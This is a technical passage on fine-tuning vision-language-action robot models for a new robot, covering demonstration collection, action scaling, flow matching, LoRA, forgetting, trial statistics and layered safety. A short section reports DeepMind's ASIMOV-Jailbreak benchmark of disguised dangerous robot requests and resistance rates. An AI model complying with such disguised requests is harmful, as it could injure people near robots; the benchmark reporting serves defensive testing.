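*DATAFARM* (2026) shows a similar early rise on a different task, with demonstrations from a planning program instead of a person. The model succeeded in 0% of runs before the extra training, 65% after 20 demonstrations, 75% after 40 or 60, and 85% after 80.

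The choice of base model can matter as much as the number of recordings. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) trained six VLAs on simulated tasks. On a set of ten tasks that differed in the layout of the objects, five of the models reached 97–99% with the full 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, an average of five per task, the same models ranged from 31% to 94%. Across all the sets of tasks, π0.5 needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations as its predecessor, π0. A count such as "fewer than 200" therefore applies to On-Device 2 and its tasks, and is of little use for predicting how many another VLA would need.

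Varying the arrangement of objects across demonstrations can help a model handle new positions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) compared two sets of 400 demonstrations on a real UR5e arm. One set used a single arrangement of objects, and the other used four arrangements that required different reaches for the same instruction. With the objects in new positions, the model succeeded in 3 of 40 runs after training on one arrangement and in 30 of 40 after training on four. With only one arrangement, the model could do well in training by linking the instruction to a memorised movement.

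That result is compatible with the usual advice to be consistent if the operator varies what the robot will have to cope with, such as where the cup stands, and keeps everything else the same, including which side the gripper approaches from. Hugging Face recommends at least 50 demonstrations, ten from each of several positions, with fixed cameras and the same way of grasping throughout. It also warns against adding too much variation too quickly.

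### Discarding bad recordings

Recordings are easiest to reject when the robot drops the object or runs out of time. LeRobot lets the operator cancel a run and record it again by pressing one key, but an operator with a leader arm in each hand needs a foot pedal or a colleague to do this.

A successful demonstration can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Cowling's demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average and began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. One of the models, Diffusion Policy, seems to have learned the pause. Its arm never started moving in 106 of 110 test runs. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and retrained the model, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. ACT and π0.5 had trained on the same pauses and always started, so sensitivity to them varies by model.

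The raw demonstrations in *DATAFARM* all completed their tasks too, yet a model trained on them got only 43.3% of the way through its test tasks on average. Changing how the planner moved the robot raised that to 84.7%. Without the adjustment to the timing of the movements, the model failed every trial.

*Imagining Recovery* (2026) describes collecting 100 demonstrations for each of three skills, then discarding runs that failed a quality check and removing idle periods. As a result, the training data contained no collisions or displaced objects. A robot trained only on perfect runs gets no examples of what to do after nudging a cup, so it may be worth keeping some runs in which the operator makes a small mistake and corrects it.

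Three faults are harder to spot because they can affect every recording in a session:

- **Misaligned timestamps.** Suppose images arrive a tenth of a second late while the hand moves at 30 centimetres per second. The recording then pairs the command to close the gripper with an image of the hand 3 centimetres short of the cup. A model that learns this will tend to close the gripper too early when it gets prompt images. Replaying the commands won't reveal the fault, because a replay doesn't use the images. Stepping through the video beside the joint readings will, since the gripper should start to close in both at once.
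- **A moved camera.** If someone knocks the camera after training, the arm tends to miss in the same direction each time. If it happens halfway through recording, the model learns two conflicting links between image and position, and its grasps become less accurate overall. Comparing the first image of each session with a saved reference image catches both.
- **Different strategies.** If one operator lifts the cup by its rim and another by its handle, the trained arm may aim between the two or change its mind halfway. Trossen Robotics' *LeRobot Dataset*, a guide from the arm maker, warns that even a change in how the operator holds a tool or where the bin sits can stop the model from learning the task.

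Software can catch some of these faults. Shen and colleagues timestamped all their sensor data from one clock and excluded any recording with a gap of more than 20 milliseconds between images. Trossen Robotics' free *Data Collection SDK* records synchronised data from the arms and cameras and converts it to LeRobot's format. Both help with timing, but a person still has to notice when two operators grasp the cup differently, preferably after the first ten recordings.

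### How long the recording takes

Google DeepMind (2026) gives neither the length of its examples nor the time between them, so any time budget has to rest on assumptions. Suppose each demonstration lasts 40 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to put the objects back. Then 200 demonstrations take

200 × (40 + 20) seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes.

Only 2 hours 13 minutes of this is recorded movement. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and leaves out set-up, breaks and training.

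| Assumption | Runs to record | Time at the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations in total, none rejected | 200 | 3 h 20 min |
| 200 in total, one run in five rejected | 250 | 4 h 10 min |
| 200 for each of four tasks, none rejected | 800 | 13 h 20 min |
| 200 for each of four tasks, one run in five rejected | 1,000 | 16 h 40 min |
| 200 in total, 17 seconds each as in Cowling's study | 200 | 2 h 3 min |
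| 200 in total, at LeRobot's default of 60 seconds plus 60 to reset | 200 | 6 h 40 min |

Recording time depends most on whether the 200 demonstrations are the total for four tasks or the number needed for each. If they are the total, each task gets 50, the minimum that Hugging Face suggests for a simple task, and the recording fits into an afternoon. If each task needs 200, recording on the same robot takes at least two long working days.

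To request training through DeepMind's SDK, a tester has to specify a task ID and a range of dates, so DeepMind evidently organises recordings by task. But one ID could cover several instructions, and the public page doesn't explain how testers should divide instructions among IDs.

Set-up can take longer than recording. If mounting the cameras, calibrating the arms and connecting the software takes four hours, set-up and recording together take a little over eight hours, a full working day before training begins, even for 200 demonstrations with one run in five rejected. A laboratory that already owns the robot and has steered it for other projects can skip most of the set-up, so two teams could record the same demonstrations and report very different times for adapting the same robot.

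## Training the model on the new robot's data

Once the recordings are complete, most of the remaining work is computing. An engineer scales the robot's recorded values to a common range, matches them to the model's inputs and outputs, trains the model to reproduce the operator's movements, chooses one of the versions saved during training, and loads it onto the robot.

Google DeepMind's testers submit their recordings through the company's SDK and later download the trained model, so they see little of the training itself. The SDK's public page lists no training options, so the steps below come from openly documented VLAs, mainly π0 and π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence.

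### What DeepMind has disclosed about On-Device 2

Google DeepMind's model card names Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Gemma as the basis of On-Device 2 but gives no other details of its architecture. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) uses the same sentence for On-Device 1, without the "1.5". The move to Gemini Robotics 1.5 is the only design change DeepMind has disclosed. It could well explain faster adaptation, but On-Device 2 may also have a newer or larger Gemma model, or more training data. Neither card gives the Gemma version or the number of weights.

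It is also unclear how much of the larger model's ability the small one retains. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* can write out intermediate steps, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves. The On-Device 2 card lists only numerical actions as output, so the small model may not be able to do this.

DeepMind did the main training with JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, but has not disclosed what hardware an adaptation uses or how long it runs. According to the SDK page, testers' recordings go to DeepMind's data service, so the adaptation probably runs on Google's computers, but that page predates On-Device 2.

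### Scaling the numbers

A robot's raw numbers have very different sizes. A joint may move through three radians, while a gripper reading runs from 0 to 1. Training adds up the errors over all the numbers, so without scaling, the largest would dominate. Many VLAs therefore rescale each number with a formula that Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, write out in full. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

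x′ = 2(x − q01)/(q99 − q01) − 1

Here x is the recorded value and x′ the scaled one. The symbols q01 and q99 stand for the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, so 1% of the values lie below q01 and 1% lie above q99. Each joint has its own pair. Nearly all scaled values then fall between −1 and 1. When the model runs on the robot, the software reverses the calculation:

x = q01 + (x′ + 1)(q99 − q01)/2

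If the percentiles of one joint are −0.5 and 1.5 radians and those of another are −1 and 1, a model output of 0.5 moves the first joint to −0.5 + 1.5 × 2/2 = 1.0 radian and the second to −1 + 1.5 × 2/2 = 0.5 radian. The same output produces a different angle on each joint, so the model depends on the stored percentiles to produce the right movement.

*VLA Foundry* (2026), a description of open training software, explains that scaling by percentiles limits the effect of faulty readings. If a sensor glitch puts a single value of 9.5 radians into the first joint's data, scaling by the minimum and maximum would squeeze all normal movement into the range from −1 to −0.6. One glitch among thousands of readings hardly changes the 99th percentile. But some models cut off values beyond the percentiles, so if the robot stretched to a high shelf in only a few moments of the recordings, it may be unable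 to reach that shelf after training.

In *E0* (2025), a model succeeded in 84.3% of simulated tasks with percentile scaling and in 7.6% with scaling by mean and standard deviation. A gap this large is probably specific to that model. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie scaled by mean and standard deviation and still trained π0 to do precise assembly work.

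The engineer also has to decide whether to normalize the new robot's data with the percentiles from the original training or compute new ones. *Normalization statistics*, Physical Intelligence's guide for π0, suggests reusing the original values if the robot was part of that training, because its normalized movements will then resemble those the model was trained on. It recommends trying new values as well and keeping whichever work better. For a robot the model has never controlled, new values are the natural choice.

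Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* that mixing two sets of data can even reverse a movement. If the vertical steps in the old data range from −1 to 3 centimetres, rescaling them to run from −1 to 1 turns an upward step of 0.5 centimetres into −0.25. If the new robot's steps range from −2 to 2 centimetres, its software converts −0.25 into a downward step of 0.5 centimetres.

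A similar problem arises when a robot learns tasks one after another and each task has its own percentiles. Hong and colleagues fixed the range in advance using eight recordings of general movements, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, that covered the space where the robot would work. On four series of real tasks, two with one arm and two with both, their method scored higher than four other ways of choosing the percentiles.

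### Matching the robot to the model's inputs and outputs

The engineer then assigns each scaled number a place in the list that the model reads or produces. In π0, the first six places hold the left arm's joints, the seventh holds its gripper, and the next seven hold the same values for the right arm. An SO101 arm has only five joints, so a pair of these arms leaves one joint place empty on each side. Physical Intelligence also defines gripper values as 0 for open and 1 for closed. If a new gripper uses the reverse, the engineer has to subtract its readings from 1 before scaling.

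The command rate needs the same care, because a new robot with a different rate carries out the same list of commands faster or slower. In π0's training data, a UR5e arm receives 20 commands per second and an ALOHA robot 50, so ten commands cover half a second on the UR5e and a fifth of a second on ALOHA.

The images need less work, because VLAs reduce them to a standard size. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 pictures from four cameras, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The model divides each picture into 256 squares, so it processes 1,024 squares at every decision, along with the instruction and the joint readings.

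### Learning to reproduce short movements

Most recent VLAs predict commands in short sequences called action chunks. Ferchau and colleagues had π0 predict 30 commands at a time, which is half a second of movement for a robot recorded at 60 commands per second. Each command has seven numbers, one for each of the six joints and one for the gripper, so a chunk has 210. Predicting the commands together gives smoother movement than predicting each one separately.

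The aim of training is to make the operator's recorded actions likely. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, write this as a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | s, T)

θ is the model's weights, N is the number of recorded moments, and Σ is the sum over those moments. For each moment, s is the images and joint readings, T is the instruction, and a is what the operator did. π_θ(a | s, T) is the probability the model assigns to that action. A moment adds 0.69 to the sum if the model assigns the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it assigns 0.9.

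Some VLAs apply this formula directly by dividing each number's range into bins and choosing one, much as a language model chooses a word. OpenVLA, an openly released VLA, uses 256 bins, so a joint that spans two radians moves in steps of slightly under half a degree.

π0 and π0.5 use **flow matching**, which avoids the bins by training the model to turn random numbers into a movement. At each step of training, the computer takes a recorded sequence a, already scaled, and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and mixes them:

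z = τa + (1 − τ)ε

τ is a random number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture z is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The model receives z and τ along with s and T, and has to predict a − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. The loss is

L(θ) = average of ‖v_θ(z, τ, s, T) − (a − ε)‖²

where v_θ is the model's prediction and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the sequence. The average runs over the recorded moments and the random choices of ε and τ.

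Suppose a single recorded value is 0.5, the random number is −0.7 and τ is 0.25. Then z is 0.125 − 0.525 = −0.4, and the model should predict 0.5 − (−0.7) = 1.2. When the robot is running, there is no recorded movement, so the software starts from random numbers, computes the model's prediction, moves the numbers a small part of the way and repeats. Starting at −0.7, ten steps of 0.12 lead to 0.5, which corresponds to 1.0 radian on the first joint in the scaling example.

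The random start helps when demonstrations differ, such as when an operator sometimes steers the arm to the left of a bottle and sometimes to the right. A model trained to directly minimise the squared error of its commands would average the two and steer toward the bottle. With flow matching, some random starts lead left and others right, though the arm can still change sides between one sequence of commands and the next.

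Other losses work too. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes adapting a version of OpenVLA to a soft robot using a loss based on the absolute difference between predicted and recorded commands.

DeepMind does not specify On-Device 2's training loss in the model card, nor does it specify a loss in its technical report on Gemini Robotics 1.5. Numerical actions would be compatible with any of these methods.

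In each training step, the computer calculates the loss on a small batch of recorded moments and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Zhu and colleagues trained π0.5, which has about 2.7 billion weights, for 4,000 steps per task with 128 moments in each batch, or 512,000 moments in all. They used eight Nvidia H20 chips with 96 GB of memory each. Two hundred demonstrations of 40 seconds each, recorded 30 times a second, contain 240,000 moments, so a run of that length would go over them about twice.

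### Which weights to change

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. This gives the model the most freedom to adapt to a new robot, but training takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer has to store extra values for each weight.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a large matrix of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

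If W is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, it contains 4 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 2,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 2,000, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers, about 3% of the 4 million. The general formula multiplies BA by a scaling factor, which Ferchau and colleagues set to 1.

The approach that uses the least compute freezes most of the model and trains only the layers that process the robot's joint readings or output its commands. VLAs with separate layers for each robot need new ones for a new body anyway, so it would be convenient if training only those layers were enough.

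Ferchau and colleagues used a UR5e arm to compare variants of these approaches on four assembly tasks, including inserting a bolt and pressing a bearing into its housing. They recorded 200 demonstrations per task, about 5.5 hours in total, and tested each variant 20 times per task. The score includes partial credit for completed steps. The memory figures exclude intermediate results of the calculation.

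| What training changes in π0 | Weights trained | Memory | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,238 million | 36.2 GiB | 0.76 |
| Vision part fully, the rest with LoRA (rank 32) | 496 million | 10.8 GiB | 0.74 |
| Everything with LoRA | 91 million | 7.0 GiB | 0.43 |
| Vision part frozen, the rest with LoRA | 81 million | 6.9 GiB | 0.14 |
| Only the part that produces movements | 315 million | 9.0 GiB | 0.15 |
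| Nothing | 0 | – | 0.00 |

LoRA with a fully trained vision part did about as well as full fine-tuning and needed less than a third of the memory. It ran on a 24 GB consumer graphics card, whereas full fine-tuning needed an 80 GB data-centre chip. With 80 runs per version, the test could easily have missed a small difference in performance. The memory saving depends on the model. For the soft robot, *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* lists a requirement of 80 GB even with LoRA, because OpenVLA has 7 billion weights.

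Training only the movement part failed, even though it has far more weights (315 million) than a few new layers would have. It probably failed because the vision part stayed frozen, since freezing that part alone was just as harmful. Yadav and colleagues froze only the language part of their models and trained the vision part, and that version could learn new tasks. But the model's training data already included their Franka arm, so the test did not involve a new robot.

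The UR5e was not entirely new to π0 either, since Physical Intelligence's guide lists this arm, with the same model of gripper, among the robots in π0's original training. Yet the unadapted model scored zero with new cameras and new tasks. Much of what π0 had to learn was evidently what its surroundings looked like, which would explain why training the vision part mattered so much. For a robot with unfamiliar joints, the model must also learn new control, so training only its input and output layers is unlikely to be enough.

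It is harder to say which method needs the fewest demonstrations, because Ferchau and colleagues used 200 per task throughout. Adjusting fewer weights, as LoRA does, should make it harder for a model to memorise a small set of demonstrations. But Yadav and colleagues, who used about 50 and 100 demonstrations for their two real-world tasks, found that LoRA did not solve this problem. The methods they compared, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, succeeded in 70–80% of runs when conditions matched the demonstrations, but in only 30–50% with new objects, backgrounds or camera views.

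DeepMind hasn't disclosed which of On-Device 2's weights it changes. If it trains on its own TPUs, it has less reason to save memory than a laboratory with one graphics card.

### Keeping earlier skills

Training a model on new recordings can erase abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Losing the ability to control ALOHA doesn't matter if the adapted model will only run on the new robot. But the model still needs to recognise objects and follow instructions that are missing from the new recordings, and to perform its first four tasks after learning a fifth.

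Zhu and colleagues measured forgetting on real robots by training π0.5 on five one-arm tasks in turn, and separately on five two-arm tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit.

| Training method | Average over five one-arm tasks | Average over five two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, new recordings only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, some old recordings mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |
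| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

After training on the one-arm tasks in series without recordings of earlier tasks, the model scored 0 on its second task, hanging up a cup. A model trained on that task alone scored 97.5. Mixing in recordings of earlier tasks, known as experience replay, prevented nearly all of the loss. It also worked better than training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps, which the team attributes to conflicts between tasks learned at the same time.

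In the one-arm series, keeping about ten old recordings in total, equal to 2% of the 500 demonstrations used for a single task, was enough to prevent forgetting on average. The share of training batches drawn from old recordings mattered more than the number kept. At 5%, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21.1 points. At 20%, it rose by 1.5 points. At 50%, it rose by 8.7 points, but the model learned new tasks less well. The team chose 20%, which lengthened training on each later task from 4,000 to 5,000 steps.

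Switching between one and two arms required more replay of old recordings. When the model learned a one-arm task, it also learned to keep the other arm still, which damaged its two-arm skills. Zhu and colleagues raised the share of old recordings to 30% and sampled two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples. The average loss across all ten tasks was then 2.7 points. This switch is a milder change than moving to a new body, because the arms and cameras stayed the same.

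Simulations gave similar results. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 when the models learned one set of tasks in sequence without replay. With replay, the change was less than one point for both. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks hardly helped. Brief retraining could restore lost skills, evidently because much of the underlying knowledge remained.

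Replay, which trains the model on old and new recordings together, preserves old skills more reliably than it teaches new ones. In *RECALL* (2026), a model trained this way succeeded in 95.6% of runs on the tasks it was meant to retain, but in only 49.2% on those it was meant to improve. *Actions as Language* (2025) points out that finding the right mixture also takes a lot of work, because every candidate needs its own training run and robot tests.

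Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, may cause less forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), models trained this way kept their earlier skills without replay, but forgetting returned when supervised training on recorded actions replaced reinforcement learning. A model on a new robot would probably need demonstrations first, because it has to succeed sometimes before it can learn this way.

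A laboratory without the original training data can instead average the weights from before and after the adaptation:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

With α at 0.5, each weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. Yadav and colleagues found that merged models kept their general skills and coped better with changes to the new task. With unfamiliar objects and scenes, the merged models put plates in a rack in more than 60% of runs and wiped a whiteboard in nearly 80%. Merging may work less well on a new body. In these tests the old weights could already control the robot, but old weights that have never controlled the new body could dilute what the model has just learned about it.

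Outsiders do not have On-Device 2's training data. DeepMind could mix some of that data into a tester's training run, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

### Choosing a checkpoint and loading it on the robot

During training, the computer periodically saves the model's weights as a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint is not always the best. When Yadav and colleagues trained a model for too long on a small set of simulated demonstrations, it first lost general skills and then began to fail even in the situations it had trained on. For Gemini language models, Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* recommends comparing the checkpoints and choosing the best one from before this overfitting begins.

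A low loss on the training recordings is poor evidence for choosing a checkpoint, because a model that memorises them also has a low loss. Demonstrations held back from training are a better first filter, after which the engineer has to try the most promising checkpoints on the robot. Yadav and colleagues chose their value of α in one unfamiliar scene and then measured success in two others. Checkpoints can be chosen and measured in separate scenes too, so that one that was lucky in the first trials doesn't look better than it is.

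The scaling percentiles have to go onto the robot with the weights, because a correct model with another robot's percentiles makes wrong movements from its first command. Physical Intelligence stores the percentiles beside each checkpoint for this reason.

The model may also have to shrink to fit the robot's computer. Jetson AI Lab's tutorial *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* shows how to run π0.5 on a small Nvidia computer for robots. It converts the model to a format suited to that computer's chip and compresses it with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. 2.7 billion weights take up 5.4 GB at the usual 16 bits, 2.7 GB at 8 bits and about 1.4 GB at 4 bits. Compression rounds the weights, so a checkpoint that worked on a large computer can behave slightly differently on the robot. The final trials should therefore use the compressed version.

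## Testing the adapted robot and making it safe to run

To find out whether the adaptation worked, developers need to run a series of trials, with rules they write down before the first run. A robot that puts a pen in a cup once may have succeeded by chance, or because the cup was in exactly the same place as in the recordings.

### Planning the trials

The scoring rules have to settle ambiguous cases before testing starts. For example, the pen might end up leaning halfway out of the cup, or the robot might drop it, pick it up again and finish after two minutes. Either could reasonably count as a success or a failure, but a tester who decides after watching the run will tend to be generous. A time limit and a one-sentence description of the finished state are usually enough. It also helps if the person scoring the videos doesn't know which model was running.

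Software could do some of the scoring. ER 2 detects success and failure from live video, which Hansen and Xu say lets it catch spills and slips partway through a task. In another of their tests, ER 2 assigned video frames to one of five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. That was better than the other models they compared, but too inaccurate to replace a human scorer.

The trials should vary whatever will vary in use. For the pen and cup, some runs should have the cup in its recorded positions, some should have it elsewhere, some should use a different pen or cup, and some should reword the instruction. Picking the cup's positions at random from a grid taped to the table is better than placing it by eye, because people soon learn where the robot does well and put the cup there.

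A success rate also needs something to compare it with. Testing the unadapted base model shows how much the new demonstrations added. Testing a small model trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, like ACT in Cowling's study, shows how much the base model's earlier training added. Replaying one recorded run without a model is an easy way to check the test. If the replay often succeeds, the objects aren't being moved enough between runs. Having a person steer the robot through the same trials gives an idea of the best its arms and grippers can do. The tester should alternate between all of these, as DeepMind did when it compared versions of Gemini Robotics 1.5.

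The tester must also record every time a person steps in, whether to nudge the cup, restart the software or press the emergency stop. A run that needed help is a failure, but the number of interventions also matters because it determines how much work the robot saves. A robot that does 60 runs an hour and needs help in one run out of twenty needs someone three times an hour. Some trials should run back to back, without anyone tidying the table in between, so that small errors accumulate, such as a cup creeping towards the edge with each attempt, and the motors of a cheap arm get hot.

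### How much a small test can establish

Robot trials are slow, so most tests are small. Suppose 15 of 20 runs succeed. The observed rate is 75%, but the true rate, which an endless series of such runs would reveal, could be a good deal lower or higher. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, p̂ is the observed share of successes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers calculated such intervals for many robots, about 95% of the intervals would contain the robot's true rate. With n = 20 and p̂ = 0.75, the formula becomes

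(0.75 + 0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.1085) / 1.192

which gives 0.53 to 0.89. The robot might fail nearly half the time, or only about one time in nine.

Suppose those 20 runs were part of a larger test with four kinds of trial:

| Kind of trial | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| New positions | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| New objects | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
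| Reworded instructions | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |
| Total | 60 of 80 | 75% | 65–83% |

The intervals for new objects and recorded positions don't overlap, so the robot almost certainly does worse with new objects. The gap between recorded and new positions could be due to chance. The total is the least useful row because it depends on how many runs of each kind the tester chose. Another 40 runs at recorded positions would have raised it without any change in the robot.

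Comparisons with a baseline need even more runs. Suppose a baseline model succeeds at 10 of the same 20 new positions. In the best case for the adapted model, it succeeds at those 10 and five more. Only those five help to separate the models, because both had the same result everywhere else. If the models were equally good, all five would favor the same model by chance once in 16 times, so even this would be weak evidence that the adapted model is better.

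The same arithmetic applies to published results. According to figures listed by gmagazine, DeepMind's flagship VLA succeeded in 92% of runs at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, with the same robot and hands. All five success rates listed for those hands are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 runs per task. If so, the intervals are 75–98% and 20–55%, and the difference is real despite the small test. DeepMind did not disclose the number of runs in its Mercedes-Benz trial, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The reported 96% would have an interval of 80–99% after 25 runs and 95–97% after 1,000.

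A Wilson interval only accounts for chance variation between trials. Repeating trials with one checkpoint can't show how well the method would work with another operator's demonstrations, a second robot of the same make, or a new training run.

### What the failures suggest

Failed runs are often more useful than the success rate, because they indicate what to fix. If the gripper always closes to the same side of the pen, the likely cause is a moved camera or a faulty calibration. With the arm stretched out 40 centimetres, a shoulder joint whose zero is off by 2 degrees puts the gripper 1.4 centimetres off target, which can easily miss a pen. If a replayed recording misses too, the problem is probably in the joints; otherwise, it is probably the camera. Misses that scatter in all directions suggest loose gears, delayed images or too few demonstrations.

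If an arm starts to pass a bottle on the left, then stops and drifts back to the right, the cause is often that some demonstrations passed the bottle on the left and others on the right. The tester can check this by starting the arm well to the left. If it then finishes without hesitating, the model can follow the left route but doesn't reliably stay on one side when it starts in the middle. Removing the recordings of the less common route and retraining works better than adding more recordings of both routes.

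If the robot succeeds only at positions used in the demonstrations, the demonstrations probably had too little variety. Marking each success and failure on a plan of the table makes the pattern visible. If the failures lie between the recorded positions, the operator should record more demonstrations there. If they all lie along the far edge, the arm may be too short, which more demonstrations won't fix.

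Sometimes the robot picks up the pen whatever the instruction, which is a form of overfitting. If the pen was on the table only in the pen recordings and the spoon only in the spoon recordings, the model could do well in training by using the objects on the table to choose the task and ignoring the instruction. To test for this, the tester puts both objects on the table and gives each instruction in turn from the same starting layout. Recording both tasks with both objects present fixes the problem, because only the instruction then distinguishes the tasks. An earlier checkpoint may also follow instructions better.

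These symptoms can have other causes, so it helps to change one thing at a time and repeat the same trials. The final success rate should come from positions not used for this tuning.

### Why a good success rate is weak evidence of safety

A robot can finish its task and still hit someone's hand on the way, so collisions should be counted separately. A short test without collisions is only weak evidence that the robot is safe. With no collisions in n runs, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), which is 4.6% after 80 runs. At 60 runs an hour, a robot with that collision rate would hit something nearly three times an hour. Getting the upper limit down to one run in a thousand takes about 3,800 runs without a collision, or 64 hours of non-stop testing. The robot may move differently after the model is retrained, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

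The demonstrations don't prepare the model for people either. Operators normally keep their hands out of the way while recording, so the model gets no examples of what to do when a hand appears between the gripper and the cup.

Google DeepMind tested On-Device 2 for safety only on "specific physical embodiments", according to the model card. The tests included red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. DeepMind tracked collision rates, motion quality, and robustness in situations unlike the training data. The card doesn't include results or name the robots, so a tester who owns a Trossen robot can't tell whether DeepMind tested the model's safety on one.

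The card excludes mobile platforms, which affects Dexmate's wheeled robots. DeepMind's tests may cover such a robot while it stands at a table, but someone else has to assess the risk of it driving between tables.

Safety results from one robot generally don't carry over to another, even when a skill does, because the harm a robot can do depends on its hardware. Suppose two arms carry out the same command at half a metre per second, one with an effective moving mass of 1 kilogram and the other with 8 kilograms. Their kinetic energies (½mv²) are 0.125 joules and 1 joule, so the heavier arm brings eight times as much energy to a collision. The arms may also differ in how far they travel before stopping, where they can trap a finger and what happens in a power cut. Many industrial arms have brakes that lock when the power fails, whereas a hobby arm like the SO101 goes limp and can drop what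 it is holding. The 200 demonstrations don't contain this information, so somebody has to establish it separately for the new robot.

### Layers of protection

Google DeepMind recommends three layers of protection around On-Device 2. An ER model checks whether an action makes sense, such as whether to hand a knife to a child. Low-level controllers plan paths that avoid collisions and regulate balance and force, so that a bad command from the VLA doesn't drive the gripper into the table. The third layer consists of safety mechanisms built for the particular hardware, which work regardless of what the AI models do. Examples are an emergency stop circuit and a laser scanner that stops the motors when someone comes close.

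On its robot safety page, Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together able to prevent accidents. This only works if the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. An ER model and a VLA that share a camera will both fail if a cloth falls over the lens, whereas a scanner with its own sensor will still detect a person.

The ER layer is also awkward to combine with an on-device model, because ER 2 needs an internet connection and On-Device 2 does not. A robot working offline has to run a different reasoning model on its own computer or go without this layer.

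Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada calls this kind of safe stop a key requirement in collaborative safety standards, the rules for robots that share a space with people. Those rules also require the stop to have a known reliability, which Google DeepMind doesn't claim. Its safety page, written for the previous generation of models, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In ER 2's model card, Google DeepMind also prohibits using its robotics models for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. ER 2 can therefore add protection, but the robot also needs a simpler system that can stop it without ER 2.

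### Testing the planner's judgement

DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with the July models to test how safely a reasoning model directs a VLA. Hansen and Xu list four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, assessing whether a task is physically feasible, and asking a person for clarification. These include refusing an unsafe call to the VLA and requesting help when uncertain. DeepMind refers readers to its Gemini Robotics 2 safety report for details.

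The benchmark includes decisions under payload and reach limits, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which matches robot benchmarks to the abilities they test. These limits differ from body to body. A full watering can that a large Dexmate robot could lift would be far too heavy for an SO101. Adapting the VLA doesn't give the ER model the new robot's limits, so a developer also has to supply them.

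Reasoning models have often violated such limits. *ARC* (2026) cites an earlier DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in which every leading model violated constraints in at least 30% of cases when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well out of date. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 made significant gains in following safety instructions and outperformed the other models in their comparison.

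ASIMOV-Agentic tests the planner, but the adaptation changes the VLA, so even a perfect score would leave many questions about a newly adapted robot unanswered. *ARC*, which proposes additional governance layers of its own, argues that the benchmark neither certifies a whole system nor addresses what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. Timing is another gap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists two other benchmarks for timely safety responses, one in simulation and one with videos, but finds that measurements of the full delay on real robots are missing.

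In November, Parada introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 as improving dexterity, reliability and safety. The safety figure that 凤凰网 reports from that release is for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. DeepMind tested Argon on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests to a robot as normal ones. Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. This is a large improvement against deliberate misuse, but it has little bearing on whether a new arm will hit somebody by accident. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, the same article gives success rates 30–100% above an earlier baseline on more than 200 real tasks, but a robot that completes tasks more often isn't necessarily safer.

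### What the standards require after a change

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects, the surroundings and the people nearby. An arm that meets Part 1 can still be part of a dangerous application, for example if it holds a knife.

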